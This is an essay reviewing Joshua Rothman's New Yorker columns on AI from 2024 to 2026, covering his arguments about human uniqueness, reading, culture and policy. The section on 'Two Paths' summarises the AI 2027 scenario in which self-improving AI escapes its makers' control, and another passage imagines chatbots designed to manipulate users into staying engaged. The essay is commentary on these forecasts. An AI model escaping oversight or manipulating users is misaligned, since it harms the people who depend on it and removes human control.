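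He kept writing Profiles, which he calls the best part of the job because they give him permission to be nosy. In July 2025 the magazine printed "Family Practice", his portrait of a doctor who is not a public figure. Last Week's New Yorker Review (2025), a newsletter that rates each issue, found it "sermon-like in its praise" but still worth reading, especially where Rothman stops treating the doctor as a hero and describes the man's everyday life, which is close to the column's material.

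### The trouble with "we"

Poole suggested to Rothman that trying to make old books relevant can easily become cringy, as it might if a teacher compared Edith Wharton's novels to social life in present-day New York. Rothman agreed, and added that he is always writing "we think this" and "you think this", though he knows there are many reasons to object to such universal claims.

He replied that everything in writing is a trade-off, which a writer should make deliberately. He wants to reach many people with something short, accessible, and broad enough for them to find a way in. He accepts that it may sometimes be "a little cringy or cheesy". He also thinks working with everyday material helps him, because it makes him keep testing abstract thoughts against practical things.

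Smith, in Splice Today, is one of the readers not included in the "we". He read "Why Can't You Just Deal with It?" during a dull week in January 2025 and found it "snoozy" magazine self-help for the affluent. He has no novel, songs or code to worry about, and when his children were on the way, he moved the furniture and felt energized. Rothman describes himself at the gym, "like a typical forty-five-year-old man", trying to beat his personal record in the deadlift, and Smith doubts that gym memberships are typical at that age.

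Smith's advice is to set a time and "just do it". This does not help much, since the column is about people who know they should do it and can't. He says his own examples, culling books and sorting photographs, are only a nuisance to him. He is also a hostile reader who spends his first paragraph on the magazine's politics. Rothman may also have meant "typical" as a joke.

But Smith has found a real weakness. Rothman takes his questions from his own life in a small town, then presents them as everybody's. Readers who recognise themselves will feel that he has described them exactly, while those who don't have no argument to consider, because he relies on recognition to persuade them. Calling this a trade-off acknowledges the drawback, but it doesn't make his "we" any more accurate.

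### Who writes it now

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who often writes about work, has also appeared in Open Questions. In *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, he says that he wrote "Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It", which The New Yorker published in June 2026. The article's web address places it in Open Questions.

Newport's article resembles a Rothman column in outline. By his own summary, it opens and closes with his high school summer job programming rough but useful tools for a consulting firm. In between, he interviews small-business owners who use AI to make similar tools. Elezea's *Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It* (2026), a blog post named after the article, quotes a passage on the early personal computers whose makers expected owners to write their own programs in BASIC, which most people found too hard. Like Rothman,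 Newport starts from personal experience, but he relies more on interviews and history, and his headline isn't a question.

It is unclear whether Newport was a guest or the magazine now shares the heading among several writers, so the byline on anything under the heading from 2026 is worth checking before crediting it to Rothman. It is also unclear whether Rothman kept to a weekly schedule in 2026. The GoldLab Foundation still called the column weekly on a page announcing its May 2026 meeting, but organisations often reuse old biographies. The latest piece in the RealClearBooks archive is from November 6, 2025, but that archive is too selective to show how often he was writing.

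## What Rothman has argued about AI since 2024

Rothman took up AI in Open Questions within about two months of starting to write weekly. *In the Age of A.I., What Makes People Unique?* (2024) opens with a visit to his barber, who had used a chatbot to write a poem for his girlfriend's birthday. The barber told it what to say because he can't rhyme very well. His girlfriend cried when she read the poem, and neither she nor a clever friend she showed it to suspected anything. Rothman wonders what people are good for if machines can do more and more of what used to set them apart. He expects the question to matter in practice because he thinks AI may replace or sideline teachers, doctors, lawyers, coders and writers, and somebody will have to say what is lost when it does.

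He draws on two books. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that "AI" is as loose a word as "vehicle" would be if there were no separate words for bikes and trucks. They are most suspicious of predictive AI, which employers and hospitals use to guess how candidates or patients will do. One product scored job candidates from video interviews, and researchers found that wearing glasses or sitting in front of bookshelves could change the score drastically.

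An experimental hospital system had a subtler fault. Its job was to work out which pneumonia patients needed to stay overnight. In the records, patients with asthma recovered faster, so the system became more likely to recommend sending them home. But they recovered faster because hospitals often put them straight into intensive care. The pattern was real, and acting on it would have removed its cause. (No hospital ever used the system.)

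The other book is *The AI Mirror* by Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, who thinks AI systems no more produce thoughts than a bathroom mirror produces a body. She argues that people have to keep choosing to be loving or honest, often when they would rather not. A chatbot that tells someone it has missed them all day has not lived through that day. Vallor fears that people who grow used to such words will forget what love and creativity involve.

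Rothman grants that all three writers may be too sceptical, and mentions that Hinton thinks it may already make sense to speak of AI systems as having emotions. He then proposes shifting the burden of proof. Whenever an AI replaces a person, he says, we should presume that something is lost, perhaps a great deal, and see its abilities as powerful "but never really humanlike".

The presumption is a good rule of thumb, since the hospital case shows how easily people overlook what went into a human judgement. It doesn't imply that the loss outweighs the gain, and the barber's girlfriend did get a poem she loved. The word "never" is harder to defend, because seven years earlier, in his Profile of Dennett, Rothman had come round to the view that minds exist in degrees. Anyone who believes that can't rule out in advance that a machine will have some of what people have. He seems to be recommending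 an attitude more than reporting a fact about machines.

### The bungalow and the radio conversation

By April 2025 Rothman was worried that people weren't giving AI enough attention. *Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?* (RealClearBooks), his next big essay on the subject, opens with his in-laws' beach bungalow. It has survived among new hotels and towers, probably because eighty per cent of the owners in the development would have to agree to a sale. When a developer made a serious offer, Rothman gave the details to ChatGPT, which produced a long report on it within minutes.

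In the essay, he argues against both believing the industry's hype and dismissing everything about AI as hype. Dismissal has become a reflex for many people who pride themselves on not believing the hype. But an exaggerated claim is better evidence about the person making it than about the machine, so someone who catches a company exaggerating still has to look at what its product can do. The bungalow is a useful example because a family might otherwise pay an adviser to help with that kind of problem. It is also only one report, and people who need advice about a price are badly placed to judge whether the advice was good.

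Rothman concludes that people outside the industry have to help decide what AI is for, and he made the same case to David Remnick on the radio that week. In the WNYC Studios episode, Remnick suggested that Rothman was more optimistic than Hinton and asked him for Hinton's main concerns. Rothman began with weapons, saying he expects the country with the best AI to have "the best robot army" and mentioning American research into automated fighter planes. He then said that anyone who worries about incompetent government should worry about automated government, in which an AI might set prison sentences or decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income Americans. He said this would give computers some of the say that people now have in how things go.

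It isn't always clear whose worries these are, because Remnick had asked about Hinton, but the examples from government fit Rothman's own 2024 column. A sentencing program could predict fairly well who will reoffend and still be a bad way to decide what someone deserves.

Remnick then asked Rothman why he had such equanimity. "Well, I don't really," Rothman said. "I'm pretty freaked out about it." But he thinks the future could go more than one way. In the first scenario he described, "we live in a science fiction novel." AI learns to improve itself and arrives within a year or two, and people get hardly any chance to intervene. He said this was Hinton's worry and that it was real. A functional government would probably step in, he added, but "we don't have one really." In the second scenario, the technology takes a while, and people can use the time to agree on limits or pass laws. He suggested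 a law to stop computers that pretend to be adults from preying on children.

Rothman draws hope from people's experience with smartphones, even though, as Remnick pointed out, "We did nothing" about them. People let phones replace their old habits with new ones, and let algorithms biased toward the provocative and alarming choose what they looked at. In 2025 Rothman's own school district was debating a ban on phones in schools. He couldn't believe it had taken so long, but at least people were talking. He said that, having touched "the hot stove of the phone," they might decide not to walk into "the furnace of AI."

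Remnick asked whether the people who build AI would also have to be its moral philosophers. Rothman said this was already happening by default, and that he, as "a humanist who works in media", was among those who should do something about it. He said plenty of people in AI think schools are a century-old institution that could just go away. He doesn't want screens to replace teachers, and he thinks teachers and parents need to say so. He knew that speaking up sounded like a ridiculous response to a "technological juggernaut", but he thought that "right now we haven't tried."

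This advice is sensible for the slow scenario but of little use in the fast one, because the phone debate that encourages Rothman came about eighteen years after the first iPhone. If he believes that both scenarios are real, he also needs a proposal that could work in a year or two, and the only one he offers depends on a kind of government that he says America doesn't have.

### Two paths

That May, Rothman returned to the two scenarios in "Two Paths for A.I." The fast path comes from *AI 2027* (2025), in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues imagine companies automating their own research and, in one ending, losing control of the result. The slow path comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and predict that the economy will need decades to absorb it. Rothman doesn't choose between the forecasts, just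 as he didn't choose between Hinton and LeCun. He concludes that on either path, people can be passive or can insist on staying in control. But insisting would mean different things on each path, because decades leave time for courts, regulators and unions to act, while in *AI 2027* a few people inside one company make the decisive choices within months.

The fast path depends on AI speeding up AI research, but research doesn't have to keep accelerating. Suppose one advance takes twelve months and the next, with AI's help, takes six. If each later advance takes half as long as the one before, any number of advances would fit into two years, since 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. If the pace doubles only once, progress is fast but people can still follow it. Rothman's first scenario requires something closer to continual acceleration, because a single doubling would leave people some time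 to intervene.

Narayanan has since allowed for such a process in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he gave at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. He defends the "normal technology" view unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. Even then, he argues, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs will change radically. If he is right, Rothman's two scenarios could both come true, with laboratories speeding up while schools and hospitals change slowly. Parents would then have years to decide what they want from classrooms but very little time to influence the models.

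### Trying and reading

*Why Even Try If You Have A.I.?* (May 2025) considers how AI might change a person's daily life. Rothman writes that most of life is repetition, but that people grow when they repeat something with variations, failing and trying again. He compares this to a spiral, which Vladimir Nabokov called a circle that "has been set free". AI can now do the trying for us, but anyone who lets it will get the result without the growth. Rothman wants people to be the pilots of their own lives, and he thinks we may soon have to remind ourselves to think, as we already remind ourselves to put down our phones and see our friends.

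Whether AI diminishes people depends largely on what they do with the effort it saves them. Someone who has a chatbot fill in a tax form and spends the evening practising the cello has given up nothing that Rothman should mind. His best reply is the example of phones, because few people seem to have used the time phones saved them in that way. But that is an argument about habits, which people can change, and he says we will be diminished only "if we're not careful".

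A month later, in "What's Happening to Reading?", he applied a similar worry to books, though he sounded more resigned. In the passage that Longreads quotes, he predicts that within a decade or so readers may routinely start with an AI-made summary or abridgment and look for the original only if they like it, as they now download a sample to a Kindle. They might switch between versions as it suits them, just as people speed up a podcast or abandon a dull television show and look up the ending. As a writer he may not want this for his own work, but he accepts that readers and their AIs will decide, and that reading and editing will then become hard to tell apart.

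The comparison with Kindle samples doesn't quite work, because a sample lets a reader judge the author's own sentences, while an abridgment removes the prose that might have made someone want the original. Helen Vendler's students had to defend a tone of voice for every line of a poem, which they couldn't have done from an abridgment. Rothman's own columns would lose less than most writing, since he builds them around one easily restated idea, which an abridgment would probably keep.

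The Longreads editor thought readers could easily take the essay as "an admission of defeat" but would find it more rewarding to take it as "a call to arms". The quoted passage contains no appeal to resist, so the first reading fits its wording better. The second makes more sense to someone who has just read "Why Even Try If You Have A.I.?".

### Mornings with Claude

*A.I. Is Coming for Culture*, published in late August 2025, is a magazine essay several times the length of a column. Rothman asks what will be left for the human imagination when machines can produce endless things to watch, read and hear. He begins by describing how he gets up before dawn to have an hour to himself, then often ends up spending it on Reddit, YouTube or a police drama.

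Rothman found that AI could be boring, "a quality in technology that I'd missed." One morning in 2024 he typed a message to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, saying that he was finally making progress on an article. Claude congratulated him and asked what the article was about. He didn't answer. Having used his phone, he found that he could put it down, and he started marking up an old draft. After that he would ask Claude or ChatGPT why tariffs are bad or why dark matter is dark, and get a short summary of the news from Perplexity, an AI search service, before picking up a book.

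This is more hopeful than anything in "Why Even Try If You Have A.I.?", but it may not last. Companies make feeds hard to put down because they earn money when people stay, and they could design chatbots the same way. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who now works at Microsoft, describes to Rothman how far that might go. A music service might greet you in a flirtatious voice and play songs it has made on the spot to affect you in particular. You might have the impression that other people, some of them fake, were listening too. Lanier says he isn't predicting this and hopes that describing it will make it less likely.

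Rothman's main worry is that AI could bury original work under a great deal of competent but formulaic imitation. He argues that AI works by detecting patterns and needs someone to tell it what is interesting. He also gives a good counterexample, a surreal comedy series called "AI OR DIE." Its three makers have never all met in person, and one of them had given up independent filmmaking. He told Rothman that with AI tools costing a few hundred dollars a month, he has the creative life he used to dream of.

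Rothman described the trio to Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Kwan found their story beautiful and said that in another life he would be doing the same. But he thinks that anyone who uses these tools now is helping the companies destroy people's shared sense of what is real, and he wants the film industry to hold back until people can reliably identify fake images. Rothman doesn't try to settle their disagreement.

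Rothman forms his own view at a lunch in memory of the novelist Edmund White, who had taught him and his friends creative writing in college. He decides that culture was always a story going on among teachers and students, poets and muses, rather than a list of works. To join, you had to learn the story and then "write your way in." He thinks endless content with nobody behind it would be meaningless by comparison. He then takes some of this back, arguing that "a catchy tune written by no one is still catchy" and that people make something of their own from what they consume, as when they put together a mix of songs for a crush.

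Rothman also runs small experiments with AI. He once gave ChatGPT his Hinton Profile and asked for fan fiction about the people in it. The story began well enough, with Hinton on the dock at midnight after "the reporter, Josh," had left, but it turned into an unexciting thriller. Rothman was relieved, and wondered whether a system with no body could make a reader's pulse race. The story may have been dull simply because his prompt was only one line long.

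The longest experiment takes place at the Whitney Museum. Rothman had uploaded his wife's dissertation on Nabokov and her essay about sacred art to ChatGPT, and he asked it what she would think of the paintings. The answers he heard through his earphones were platitudes. For Edward Hopper's "Second Story Sunlight", which shows two women on a balcony, he typed a careful prompt instead, and ChatGPT wrote a short essay on light that works like grace. Rothman writes that it evoked his wife as a shadow might evoke a person.

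At home he showed her the painting. She noticed that the women seem to be in two different houses and dressed for different weather. She called the picture disturbing, then decided the word was too strong and asked what he had thought. He concludes that real people "never say quite what you expect."

The ending is good, but its comparison between ChatGPT and Rothman's wife is unfair. Rothman had told ChatGPT that the painting came from a secular age and had spiritual elements, and that it should use the essay on sacred art, so the ideas he liked were partly his own and partly his wife's. He asked her an open question but never simply asked ChatGPT what was strange about the picture, and he was testing only the chatbots of mid-2025. He had a better reason for asking her, which he could have taken from Vallor: he wanted his wife to tell him what she thought, and a chatbot couldn't do that even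 if it guessed her thoughts perfectly.

### The columns of 2026

The reading list for WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, a New Yorker Radio Hour episode from November 2026, credits Rothman with "Will A.I. Still Take Our Jobs?" and "Can A.I. 'Go Rogue'?". Their web addresses place both in Open Questions. WNYC gives no dates for them, but the list accompanies a review of the year.

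In April 2025, Rothman complained to Remnick that there wasn't enough discussion of AI. But by November 2026, according to WNYC, people were constantly discussing job loss, economic collapse and even human extinction, and the backlash against data centres had become a key issue in the midterm elections.
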